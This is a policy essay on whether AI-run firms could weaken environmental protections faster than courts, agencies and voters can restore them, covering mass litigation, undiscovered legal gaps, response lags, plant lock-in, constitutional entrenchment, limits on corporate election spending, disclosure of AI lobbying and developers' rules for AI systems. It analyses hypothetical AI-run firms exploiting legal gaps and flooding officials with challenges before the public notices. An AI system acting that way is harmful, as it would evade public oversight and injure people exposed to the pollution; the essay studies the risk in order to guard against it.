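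A firm could then challenge many rules at once. If it brought 50 challenges, each with an independent 5% chance of success, it would have a 92% chance of winning at least one. Real cases are not independent, because courts apply the same doctrines to all of them. A loss can also set a precedent that strengthens other rules, so a careful firm would choose its cases. But the agency has to defend every rule it wants to keep, and its lawyers may be too busy to defend each one well.

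Time limits protect some older rules. The Clean Air Act generally allows only 60 days to challenge a national rule. For many other federal rules the limit is six years, and in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the six years begin when the rule first injures the challenger. A company that opened a truck stop in 2018 could therefore challenge a 2011 rule on card fees. An AI-run firm could form new companies cheaply, and each one that did real business under an old rule might have its own six years to sue.

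AI could also find gaps in the law that nobody has noticed. *Legal Zero-Days* (Greg Sadler and Nathan Sherburn, 2025) uses the computer security term "zero-day" for undiscovered flaws in law that could cause serious disruption immediately, without a lawsuit first. Its main example is Australia's constitution, which bars foreign citizens from Parliament. In 2017 several members discovered they held a second citizenship, and some resigned before any court ruled. The High Court then disqualified five politicians, including the deputy prime minister, and the government temporarily lost its majority.

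Sadler and Sherburn wrote "legal puzzles" to test whether AI models could find flaws of this kind in legislation. They concluded that the models of the time could not do so reliably but that later ones might. AI has since improved so much that this result is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The old form that took islanded plants out of the Acid Rain Program is a similar gap, although companies still asked EPA to confirm it. A firm that found a clearer gap might not need to ask and could start building before regulators knew the gap existed. Legislators could also use AI to search a bill for gaps before passing it.

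Courts cannot speed up as easily as litigants can. The D.C. Circuit has 11 active judgeships, and its judges have to decide each case themselves even if software summarises the briefs. A large increase in filings would therefore slow cases down. Whichever rule applied in the meantime would stay in force longer, which would help a firm that had won a stay but hurt one that had to comply while it waited.

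Judges can also punish bad filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and courts around the world have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. The lawyer who signs a document is responsible for checking it, which limits how many documents an AI-run firm could file through one person. Sanctions deter false and frivolous claims, but they would not stop a firm from filing 50 accurate, well-argued challenges.

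Citizens benefit from cheaper litigation too. AI can compare a plant's public emissions reports with its permit and draft the notice required before a suit. A court can order a losing polluter to pay the other side's legal costs. Individuals, unlike companies, may also represent themselves, though people without lawyers tend to do badly.

Cheaper litigation would probably help firms more than citizens in challenges to rules, because a firm almost automatically has standing to challenge a rule that costs it money. Citizens would gain more in suits to enforce rules, provided that someone has measured the pollution and the courts still let them sue. Even then, the xAI case shows that a well-represented group can win twice in court while the turbines keep running.

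## Whether firms could outpace human politics

AI-run firms might be able to finish polluting before the law can stop them, as xAI may do in Southaven. This depends on how long it takes to weaken a protection, how long people take to notice the change and restore the protection, and how soon the harm becomes irreversible.

The response lag is the time from the start of a harm, or the weakening of a law, to an effective legal correction. It includes the time needed to notice the problem and to restore protection. Firms outpace politics if they do irreversible harm within that lag, or if they win new changes before opponents undo the old ones. Suppose a firm won a looser rule every six months and opponents needed five years to correct each one. From the fifth year on, about ten looser rules would be in force at any time, even though opponents eventually corrected every one.

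How soon harm becomes irreversible depends on the pollutant. Soot falls out of the air within days or weeks, so a city's air clears soon after a plant closes, although the deaths the soot caused can't be undone. Lead can permanently damage a child's brain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2013 that 15% to 40% of the carbon dioxide people emit before 2100 will stay in the air for more than a thousand years. A late correction therefore stops new carbon dioxide emissions but does little about past ones.

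### How long legal changes take

EPA made one of its fastest changes early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On 23 March 2020, the American Petroleum Institute asked EPA to temporarily waive "non-essential compliance obligations" (Macchiarola, 2020). Its seven-page list of examples included leak checks, smokestack tests and air monitoring at refinery fences. The Institute suggested one policy for everyone because separate company requests would be a burden to file and track.

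EPA issued a policy three days later and made it retroactive to 13 March. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020) explains that EPA would not seek penalties for routine monitoring and reporting missed because of the pandemic. The policy did not waive pollution limits. The timing does not prove that the letter led to the policy, since the pandemic was keeping inspectors and contractors at home. Nine states sued in May, and EPA ended the policy on 31 August.

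Presidential exemptions took a little longer. On 12 March 2025, EPA invited companies to apply, and its *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* set a deadline of 31 March. President Trump signed the first exemption on 8 April, according to EPA's *Presidential Proclamation*. Olalde (2026) reports in *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation’s Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* that about 250,000 people live within a mile of the exempted plants, which are in 38 states and Puerto Rico.

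The speed of the first exemption is partly misleading, because opponents had more than two years to get a court ruling before any extra pollution began. The exemption covers two years from July 2027, when stricter limits for coal and oil plants were due to take effect. Sixteen months after the first exemption, *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (Buckley, 2026) described the legal challenge from the perspective of a lawyer who used to defend EPA's rules for the Justice Department.

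Congress can also move quickly when it bypasses its usual veto points. Under the Congressional Review Act, a simple majority in each house can cancel a recent agency rule, and senators cannot filibuster. In February 2025, EPA sent Congress three waivers that had let California set its own vehicle standards, and labelled them rules. Congress voted to cancel them, and the president signed the resolutions in June. The Act bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form, so restoring a rule is much harder than cancelling it. EPA tried the same approach with four more waivers in 2026. Mondaq's *District Court Enjoins EPA From Reclassifying California’s Clean Air Act Waivers* reports that in September a court blocked EPA from relabelling them but left Congress free to vote.

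Writing a major rule takes years, though researchers disagree about how many. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), by Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger regulation, found an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules, and 3.8 years for those finished in the first half of 2016. According to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), the same study put EPA's average at almost four years, counting from a rule's first appearance on the government's agenda. The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* counts from the first formal notice, which comes later, and finds a median of 401 days across agencies. It still puts a significant rule from EPA's air office at about two and a half years.

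Other estimates are both higher and lower than that figure. Johnson's *Ossification's Demise?* found that EPA generally finished the rules in one sample within a year and a half to two years. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules it reviewed took about four years on average, with one taking nearly 14. Long delays go back to at least 1990, when EPA's average was more than three years, according to GAO's *Clean Air Rulemaking* (1995). Two to four years is a fair estimate for a contested air rule.

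That estimate leaves out the time before an agency starts work on a rule. In a study of the Interior Department, The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020) reports that when a statute ordered a specific rule, the median wait for the first draft was just over a year. When Congress had granted broader powers, the wait was many years.

Repeals go through the same procedure but can move faster. EPA finalized its repeal of the endangerment finding less than seven months after proposing it, while the finding itself had come ten years after the first petition for limits on car emissions. A repeal can rest on a legal argument, without the evidence about health, technology and cost that a new limit needs.

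Courts are also slow, which can protect a rule already in force. Associated Press' *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (2026) reports that in June 2026 three D.C. Circuit judges unanimously refused EPA's seven-month-old request to strike down its own soot limit. EPA had estimated that the limit would prevent 4,500 early deaths, and abandoning it will now require a new rule or a win in a higher court. Delay can also favour a looser policy. *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy* (Guillén, 2026) covers a July 2026 ruling that upheld a policy from Scott Pruitt's time at EPA, about eight years after he left in July 2018.

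Restoring a weakened rule often has to wait for an election, because the officials who weakened it rarely want it back. If a president who wanted to restore the power plant carbon limits took office in January 2029 and EPA then needed two and a half years, new limits would arrive in mid-2031, almost five years after the September 2026 repeal.

| Protection weakened | Time taken to weaken it | Time taken to correct it |
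|---|---|---|
| Penalties for missed monitoring (2020) | 3 days from the industry's letter | 5 months |
| Toxic air limits for coal and oil plants (2025) | 27 days from EPA's invitation | First exemption ends in 2029 |
| California's vehicle standards (2025) | 4 months from EPA's report to Congress | No correction by September 2026 |
| Carbon limits for power plants (2026) | 15 months from the proposal | Almost 5 years, unless a court acts sooner |
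| Drinking water rules for fracking (2005) | 8 years from the court ruling | No correction after 21 years |

Protection was weakened in all of these cases, so they show how fast a change can happen, not how often firms get one. The quick routes avoided both an ordinary vote in Congress and a public comment period. Guidance and enforcement policies are also quick to reverse, so their lag depends mainly on when someone who wants to reverse them takes office.

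### How long people take to notice

People can restore a protection only after they learn what harm its loss is causing, and learning this has sometimes taken longer than any legal procedure. Americans burned leaded petrol for four decades before the geochemist Clair Patterson showed how far it had spread lead through the environment.

Changes to monitoring and public notice can lengthen this part of the lag. While EPA's 2020 policy was in effect, neighbours of a refinery that missed its leak checks could not tell whether it had stayed within its limits. EPA's proposal on public notice for minor-source permits would also delay notice in any state that stopped consulting residents. In Marketplace's *Proposed EPA rollbacks could nix public comment requirements for data centers*, Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center says that these sources include data centres and some power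 plants. EPA replied that the proposal changes no emission standard, but residents could still first hear of a plant when its turbines start.

### What a delay costs

Suppose an activity does harm at a rate of E a year when the law is weakened, and grows continuously at rate g. After t years it does harm at a rate of Ee^(gt). Adding up the harm over a response lag of T years gives

H = E(e^(gT) − 1) / g

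Dividing H by E converts the total harm into years of harm at the starting rate. With no growth, a four-year lag results in four years' worth of harm.

| Growth of the activity | 1-year lag | 4-year lag | 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, continuous | 1.0 | 4.2 | 11.7 |
| Data-centre electricity, as projected to 2030 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 22.5 |
| 30% a year | 1.1 | 7.1 | 48.7 |
| Doubling every year | 1.4 | 21.6 | 1,476 |

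At ordinary growth rates, the harm is roughly proportional to the lag. If the activity doubles every year, more than half of the harm over four years comes in the fourth year. Cutting the lag from four years to two would then avoid 80% of the harm, compared with about half at 3% growth. A slow political system does far worse against a fast-growing industry than its record with older industries would suggest.

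The second row uses figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 in 2030, about 3% of world demand. The agency raised the projection to 1,000 in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The revised projection implies growth of about 15.6% a year, a little slower than the 17% rise in 2025. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that rise, along with a 3% rise in the world's total electricity use that year.

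Data centres as a whole are thus growing at a rate much closer to ordinary growth than to annual doubling. The newest ones have grown much faster, with capacity at the 93 AI-specific sites the IEA tracks rising tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts. That pace cannot last long at these sites, because they will have only about 50 gigawatts in total when finished.

The harm from electricity use depends partly on the power source. A data centre that runs on solar power adds little to air pollution, while one with its own gas turbines may pollute the air around nearby homes. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewables and nuclear power will supply half of the world's electricity by 2030. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) reports that the agency expects emissions from electricity to stay roughly flat while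 demand grows by 3.6% a year.

Data centres will probably do worse than that average. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish news report on the IEA's November outlook, reports that their emissions are expected to rise 70% by 2030. The agency expects data centres in the European Union to get about 70% of their power from renewables, while American ones get about 60% from gas and Chinese AI data centres about half from coal. If the 70% rise takes five years, data centres would emit as much during a four-year lag as they would in about 5.0 years at the starting rate, slightly less than the figure for electricity.

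### Plants that outlast the rules

The formula assumes that the harm stops when the law changes, but new laws often apply only to new plants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set its strictest standards for new sources and left many existing coal plants alone, and some of those ran for another 40 years. If an industry doubled every year for four years, it would be doing harm at 16 times its starting rate. If a new law then stopped growth but let existing plants run for another 30 years, they would add 480 years' worth of harm at the starting rate to the 21.6 years' worth from the lag.

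New gas plants can lock in emissions for decades. By August 2026, developers had planned about 180 gigawatts of new gas plants linked to American data centres, nearly as much gas capacity as the European Union has. The IEA does not expect developers to build all the planned data centres, so many of these plants may never be built. If a third of the 180 gigawatts were built, ran at 60% of capacity and emitted 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the plants would emit about 126 million tons a year. Over 30 years, that comes to about four fifths of what the US energy system emits in one year.

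Building a plant also gives more people a reason to defend it. Before construction, a stricter limit reduces a developer's expected profit. Afterwards, it threatens the workers' jobs, the county's tax revenue and the lender's loan. The workers, county and lender can all anticipate these losses, and those who expected to lose from the Waxman-Markey bill lobbied more effectively than those who expected to gain.

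Lock-in is a strong tendency, but owners do close plants early. American coal power has fallen by more than half since 2007, mainly because gas and later renewables became cheaper. A gas plant built for one data centre may also run less once the site gets a grid connection.

### Local resistance to data centres

Residents have organised against data centres, although Olson's theory predicts that they will rarely organise against a firm. A data centre is easy to see, its noise and demand for water affect particular neighbours, and people blame it for their electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project run by an AI security company, counted $64 billion of American projects that were blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025 after meeting local opposition. Most of that value was in delayed projects, and delays can have causes other than opposition.

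Local governments can act within weeks. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents fought a project whose developer would not name the eventual user. That month, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre, but the developer then pursued a redesigned version outside the city's control. A moratorium protects one place for a limited time, so it helps much more against noise than against greenhouse gases.

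Voters in Georgia took longer to have an effect. The state's Public Service Commission regulates its largest electricity company, Georgia Power. In November 2025, voters angry about their bills organised and replaced two of the five commissioners, both Republicans, with Democrats who won by wide margins. A lawsuit had delayed the election by three years, and it came too late to affect the largest decision. In December, a few weeks before the new members took their seats, the old commission approved about 10 gigawatts of new power supply, mostly for data centres.

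### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known case of rapid environmental action concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in fridges, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, disputed the evidence for years. In May 1985 British scientists reported that Antarctica was losing much of its ozone every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. The treaty first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and by 1992 governments had agreed to end almost all production in those countries by 1996.

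In 1986 DuPont switched to supporting international limits on CFCs. It expected American restrictions anyway, and a treaty would bind its foreign rivals too. It was also well placed to sell substitutes, which cost more and would find few buyers while CFCs stayed legal. Yet on 4 March 1988 its chairman still told senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Twenty days later, after a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

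An AI-run firm selling a cleaner process would have the same reason to lobby for a strict limit, and could do so as fast as a polluter could lobby against one. But only a few companies made CFCs, and they could profit from the replacements. Few oil or gas producers are in that position. The lag before the treaty was also 13 years rather than 28 months if one counts from the 1974 warning. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 state until about 2066.

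### Faster governments

Governments can already shorten their procedures in an emergency. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), federal agencies issued 128 of 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025 without first publishing a proposal, and 55 of those 128 responded to COVID-19. Outside the pandemic years, agencies did this only two to ten times a year. The law lets them skip the proposal for "good cause", such as a threat to public safety, so an agency could in principle restore an environmental protection this way. But many of the pandemic rules handed out aid, which few people would sue to stop, while a polluter would have a strong reason to challenge an expensive limit.

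AI could help regulators with both parts of the lag. Kolt expects AI agents to enforce law as well as use it, and software can already monitor for pollution around the clock. The UN Environment Programme, for example, uses satellites and AI to find large methane leaks and alert the governments and companies responsible. Leaks are now noticed much sooner, but most alerts still get no response. In 2025 the programme reported a response rate of 12%, up from 1% a year earlier.

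The Department of Transportation aims to draft rules with AI in 30 days. Even if EPA could draft a new air limit that quickly, it would still have to take public comments, answer them and defend the limit in court. A government that does not want the limit would have no reason to draft it faster, and could use the same software to repeal other rules.

### Do institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will determine how fast the effects arrive. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials unless somebody finds a way to speed those up too. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute,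 April 2025), argues at greater length that AI's social effects will unfold over decades.

A firm whose software wrote a thousand petitions a day might still have to wait for an official to read them, and its new plants might have to wait for turbines and transformers. The IEA reports similar constraints on data centres, where shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections are limiting growth.

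Other researchers expect much faster growth once AI can replace most human labour. In 2023 the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu judged it plausible that AI could push economic growth to 30% a year, roughly ten times its usual pace, but thought high confidence unwarranted. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that robots which build factories and more robots could eventually double industrial output in about a year or less. No industry has yet worked this way, and robots would still need land, ore and energy.

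Regulation is one of the bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues list, along with professional norms, organisational inertia and political pushback. Lobbyists cannot do much about a shortage of transformers, but they can try to remove a permit requirement. A shortage can also create pressure to remove such requirements, which happened with islanded power plants because of long waits for grid connections. So institutions may control how quickly AI has effects for a while and then lose some of that control, because the firms they delay have the strongest reason to change them. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes another IEA report, which found a widening gap between the growth of AI infrastructure and the reform of the systems around it.

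### When firms would win the race

AI-run firms would outpace politics most easily if all the conditions in the table held at once.

| Condition | Does it hold in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Weakening a protection is quicker than restoring it | Yes for exemptions and fast-track votes in Congress; less so for guidance |
| Officials are willing to grant what firms ask | Often at EPA; much less in many towns and counties |
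| People notice the harm late | For some pollutants; data centres themselves attract attention |
| The harm, or the plant behind it, outlasts the correction | Yes for carbon dioxide and most power plants |
| The activity grows many times over within the lag | Only at the newest AI data centres |
| AI systems make the firms' main decisions | No, people still run the large polluters |
| Governments do not speed up as much as firms | Unclear |

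Firms can win on a single rule even if not every condition holds. Human managers dealing with sympathetic officials have already obtained exemptions within weeks, and opponents may need years to undo them. AI-run firms could request exemptions more often and for smaller gains, but an official would still have to agree to each one.

Fast industrial growth would affect whether firms could outpace politics more than any other condition. At the growth rate the IEA projects for data-centre electricity, a five-year lag would allow as much harm as about 7.3 years at the starting rate. If automated industry doubled every year, the same lag would allow about 45 years' worth. To hold the total to 7.3 years' worth, a government would have to notice the harm, change the law and put the change into effect within about two years and seven months. EPA's air office needs roughly that long just to write a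 significant rule.

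## Protections that are harder to lobby away

An environmental protection that would take years to restore is worth securing before anyone lobbies against it. Lawmakers can require more than an ordinary vote to change it, limit who may spend money on changing it, or strengthen the position of people who want to keep it. AI developers can also restrict what their systems will do for a firm that wants to remove it.

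### Constitutional rights

Entrenchment makes a rule harder to repeal than ordinary law, usually by writing it into a constitution. Montana's 1972 constitution guarantees a "clean and healthful environment". To remove those words, opponents would need two thirds of the legislature or signatures from a tenth of the state's voters, and then a majority in a statewide vote, so a firm could not do it without the public knowing.

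Sixteen young Montanans relied on this guarantee in *Held v. Montana*, which they filed in 2020. State law barred agencies from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed the environmental effects of projects such as mines and power plants. The Montana Supreme Court (2024) ruled in December that the guarantee includes a stable climate. The vote was 6–1, according to Missoula Current. The trial judge had found that the state's emissions were a substantial factor in harming the plaintiffs.

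The legislature responded within about five months. *Youth climate activists return to court, sue state over environmental laws* (Drew, 2025) describes three of the new laws. One lets agencies study a project's emissions, but they "may not withhold, deny, or impose conditions on any permit" because of the study. Another limits the review to direct effects, which seems to exclude emissions from customers burning Montana coal. The third bars the state from setting stricter air standards than the federal government's. This restriction matters more now that EPA has repealed most federal greenhouse gas limits.

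Thirteen of the plaintiffs asked the state's Supreme Court to hear a challenge to these laws directly. The court refused in December 2025 and sent them to the lower courts, so a final answer could take years (Eggert 2026, *Montana Supreme Court Denies Held Plaintiffs’ Bid to Block Laws*). The guarantee stopped the legislature from forbidding the study of emissions, but so far it has not kept the legislature from making that study pointless.

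Plaintiffs do worse without such a guarantee. The US Constitution does not mention the environment. In June 2026, a federal appeals court refused to revive a suit by 22 young people against President Trump's orders promoting energy production. The judges called the claimed harms speculative and said courts could not grant what the plaintiffs wanted, according to KBZK's *Federal appeals court denies request to revive youth climate lawsuit*.

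Courts can also leave a right largely unenforced. Pennsylvania added environmental rights to its constitution in 1971, but its courts gave them little effect until 2013. That year the state's Supreme Court struck down parts of a law, backed by the gas industry, that had forced towns to allow drilling in every zone, including residential ones. Because the change came from how judges read the same text, firms have a reason to care who the judges are, and in both states voters elect them.

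### Rules against going backwards

Non-regression is the principle that a state may improve environmental protection but not reduce it. France added it to its environmental code in 2016. The following year, its highest administrative court used the principle to cancel part of a decree that had exempted small motor-sport tracks and leisure venues from environmental assessment.

The French principle is part of an ordinary statute, so it restrains ministers but not Parliament. In 2020 Parliament let sugar-beet growers go back to using a class of insecticides it had banned because they harm bees. The Constitutional Council accepted this because the exemption covered one crop for a limited time. In August 2025 the Council struck down a much broader exemption that farm lobbies had wanted for one of these insecticides, acetamiprid. It based that decision on France's Environmental Charter, which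 has constitutional force.

American law has narrower versions. Congress has forbidden the Department of Energy to weaken an appliance efficiency standard after adopting it. In January 2001 the department required new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. The Bush administration lowered this to 20%, and a federal appeals court restored the original standard in 2004. But the rule does not bind Congress, which used the Congressional Review Act in May 2025 to cancel efficiency standards for tankless gas water heaters.

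### Treaties and the 2025 climate opinion

Treaties bind a country's legislature as well as its agencies. Under the Paris Agreement, each new national climate target has to go further than the last. But a country can leave on a year's notice, and in January 2026 the United States left for the second time, on the president's decision alone.

A country that leaves a climate treaty may still have a duty to protect the climate. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said in a unanimous opinion that states have this duty under customary international law, which also binds states outside the treaties. A state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies, and the court mentioned fossil fuel production, exploration licences and subsidies as possible breaches. A government that loosened its limits at a firm's request could not use the new law as a defence,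 because international law does not accept a state's own legislation as an excuse.

The opinion is advisory, so it does not bind anyone directly. Judges elsewhere can draw on it, but the United States has not accepted the court's general jurisdiction since the 1980s, and an American cement plant could safely ignore it.

### When entrenched rules are wrong

Entrenchment also protects mistakes, such as a limit that turns out to be pointless or that blocks a cleaner technology nobody foresaw. Polluters can entrench their own interests too. In 2014 Missouri's voters narrowly added a right to farm to the state constitution, and opponents feared that large livestock operations would use it against pollution rules.

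Lawmakers can reduce this problem by entrenching the result they want and leaving the numerical limit to ordinary law. In the invented cement works example, a constitution that fixed the cap at 100 tons would forbid even a sensible increase. If it instead guaranteed neighbours air that does not make them ill, lawmakers could raise the cap to 150 tons but not to 250, because people fall ill above 200. However, a court would have to decide what level of emissions makes people ill, and the firm would pay for evidence on that question.

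The enforcement problem has no equally simple answer. Even so, an entrenched right shifts the more expensive work to those who want to weaken it. Kang's estimates suggest that blocking a change in Congress costs far less than passing one, and a constitution gives defenders more chances to block changes.

### Companies and election money

Montana and Hawaii are trying to stop corporations from spending on politics. KTVU's *New Hawaiian law limits corporate spending on politics* (2026) traces the legal theory behind these efforts to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. States create corporations and decide what powers they have. If a state never gives them the power to spend on elections, the theory goes, a right to do so has no meaning. The theory is meant to avoid *Citizens United*, which protected corporate election spending.

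Hawaii's governor signed its law, Act 11, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. It covers spending on candidates and ballot measures, applies to out-of-state companies doing business in Hawaii, and exempts genuine news and commentary. Montana's voters approved a similar measure, Initiative 194, on 3 November 2026, with about 65% in favour (Thomas, 2026, *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*). Montana had banned corporate election spending before, in 1912, after mining magnates known as the Copper Kings dominated its politics, but the US Supreme Court struck down that ban in 2012.

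| | Hawaii's Act 11 | Montana's Initiative 194 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Challengers | A Hawaii think tank; the US Chamber of Commerce | The Frontier Institute, the state Republican Party and others |
| State's position | Defending the law | Attorney general will enforce it but not defend it |
| Latest known stage | Awaiting rulings in both suits (13 November) | In force from January unless a court blocks it (1 December) |

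The details for Hawaii come from Wing's *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (2026), written for a group that supports the law. Skadden's *Michigan And Montana Voters Approve Ballot Measures Further Restricting Corporate Political Spending* (2026) advises companies to stop political activity in Montana from January unless a court steps in.

Both laws will probably lose in the lower courts. Holtzman Vogel's *Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending* notes that the Montana measure conflicts with *Citizens United* and with a 1978 ruling that protects corporate spending on ballot questions. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, told the court that the initiative "plainly violates the First Amendment", according to Nossaman's *Compliance Notes* (2026). O'Brien's *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban* (2026) reports that the initiative's sponsor has asked to defend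 it in Knudsen's place.

The legal theory has an obvious difficulty. If a state could avoid the First Amendment by withholding a power, it could charter newspaper companies that had no power to criticise the governor. Hawaii's law exempts news, but the theory would still allow a state to pass a law without that exemption. Supporters can reply that the Supreme Court has never ruled on a law written this way, and conflicting decisions from different courts might persuade it to take the case.

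Ordinary organisations also have a real grievance. Thomas (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Challenges Montana Anti-Dark Money Initiative Days After Voters Approve It* that the president of the chamber of commerce in Kalispell, Montana, worried the initiative would stop the chamber from supporting a local school levy.

Even if the laws survive, people can still spend their own money. In MTPR's *'Montana Plan' ballot initiative aims to end dark money spending in Montana* (2026), Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, which tracks political spending, predicts that donors will find another way. In 2004, for example, Don Blankenship, who ran the coal company Massey, spent about $3 million of his own money to help elect a judge to West Virginia's highest court while Massey was preparing to appeal a $50 million verdict. The judge later voted to overturn the verdict, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that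 he should have stepped aside. Neither new law would have stopped Blankenship's spending.

Jeff Mangan, who wrote the Montana initiative, replies that donors will hold back once their names appear on attack ads. That may deter some of them. The laws would restrict a company with no human members the most, because no owner could lawfully spend in its place. They would not affect requests like the one that led to EPA's acid rain memo, because they cover elections, not lobbying. Montana's initiative is also an ordinary statute, so the legislature can repeal it.

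Michigan's Proposal 2, which 81% of voters approved in November 2026, is narrower. It bars political contributions by regulated gas and electricity utilities and by large government contractors. Two utilities, DTE and Consumers Energy, have sued, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Federal judge limits Michigan Proposal 2 enforcement amid legal battles* (2026). The contractor rules are more likely to survive in court than a general ban, because a federal appeals court unanimously upheld a similar federal rule in 2015 as a guard against corruption.

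### Disclosure of AI lobbying

Disclosure rules have done better in court than bans. The Supreme Court upheld compulsory registration for lobbyists in 1954. Under current law, an AI system that contacts officials may not count as a lobbyist. Congress could close that gap by requiring each company to report how many times its software contacted officials, which provisions it raised, and which person approved the campaign. The public would then know which companies asked EPA for the acid rain memo.

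Companies would have reasons to avoid registering. Nossaman reports that in November 2026 the White House told its staff to get approval before discussing policy with registered lobbyists in the White House complex. If AI systems stay outside the definition of a lobbyist, firms that use them benefit from a rule like this.

Courts will probably accept disclosure rules only if they are fairly precise. On 2 December 2026 a federal judge temporarily stopped Michigan from treating the Mackinac Center, a think tank, as a political committee under Proposal 2. The judge wrote that the expanded disclosure rules seemed to reach "anyone engaged in issue discussion at any time", according to CBS News' *Federal judge grants temporary restraining order to Mackinac Center against Proposal 2*.

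Requiring labels on the messages themselves is riskier still. In September 2026 another judge barred Montana from enforcing its ban on election deepfakes against a former lawmaker and his political committee (Yellowstone Public Radio, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*, 2026). A court had already struck down Hawaii's deepfake law, which required a disclaimer. Requiring reports to a public register about contacts with officials interferes with speech much less than these laws, which regulated what people could publish to voters.

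A company could also have a trade association or a human consultant present its research to officials. Counting spending as well as contacts would catch part of this, because the company would have to report what it paid the consultant, but it would not catch an executive who reads an AI-written brief and phones a senator.

### Verified comments

Agencies can check that the people named on public comments exist and agreed to send them. Fake comments were a problem even before chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million in favour of repeal, and one college student used software to submit 7.7 million against it.

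The simplest check is a confirmation message that the supposed sender has to answer before the comment counts. An agency could instead phone randomly chosen senders. If it reached 400, it could usually estimate the share of comments that were fake to within five percentage points. Staff in the South Coast case heard back from far too few people to make that estimate.

Verifying commenters' identities can silence people who need anonymity, such as a refinery worker who wants to report that the plant skips its leak checks. Agencies could confirm identities privately and publish comments without names, although the worker would have to trust the agency to keep the secret. They could also exempt comments that offer evidence from verification, because the value of a leak report does not depend on how many people sent it.

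A check of this kind stops a campaign from impersonating people, but not from recruiting real people to send its messages. If CiviClick's account of its campaign is right, most of the 20,000 senders would have passed the check.

### Rules inside AI systems

Developers could make AI agents refuse some lobbying work. A strict rule would forbid an agent from campaigning for weaker protections of human life, no matter who asked. A looser rule would allow this only under the client's name and on the instruction of a named person who had read an estimate of the consequences. Law-following AI would not have to obey either rule, because the lobbying is lawful.

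Anthropic and OpenAI publish the principles they train their models on, and neither set contains such a rule. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to follow relevant laws, as a conscientious professional would, and to be even-handed on political questions by default. It also absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. Claude could write an honest brief for a looser emissions limit without breaking any of these rules.

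Anthropic's constitution for Claude warns that future laws might make harmful concentrations of power more likely, and adds that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. Although this passage is about power, a developer could treat habitability protections in the same way.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec require models to comply with applicable laws. Models may write general persuasive political content, but they may not help manipulate the views of particular people or groups. These rules clearly allow an article in favour of looser limits, but it is less clear whether they allow a brief tailored to one senator.

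The companies' rules for customers have been stricter. Anthropic banned all lobbying with its models until September 2025, then narrowed the ban to deceptive and voter-targeting uses after customers complained that it hindered policy research and civic education. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 still prohibited lobbying. Such bans may have little effect, given that chatbots never refused political persuasion in the 2026 benchmark. They are also open to lobbying themselves, because a developer can drop a ban whenever its customers object.

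A strict rule would require somebody to decide what counts as weakening a protection, even in mixed or disputed cases. The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped greenhouse gases while taking away some of EPA's existing powers over them. A shorter environmental review could speed up a solar farm or a gas plant. Supporters of EPA's acid rain memo say it clarified the law and took nothing away.

If AI developers made those rulings, a few companies would decide which policies other firms could get AI help to pursue. An agency's published estimates of illness and death would be a more legitimate test, but officials can stop producing them. In its January 2026 rule on gas turbines, EPA declined to put a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting soot and ozone. An independent scientific panel would be harder to silence, although firms would try to influence who sat on it.

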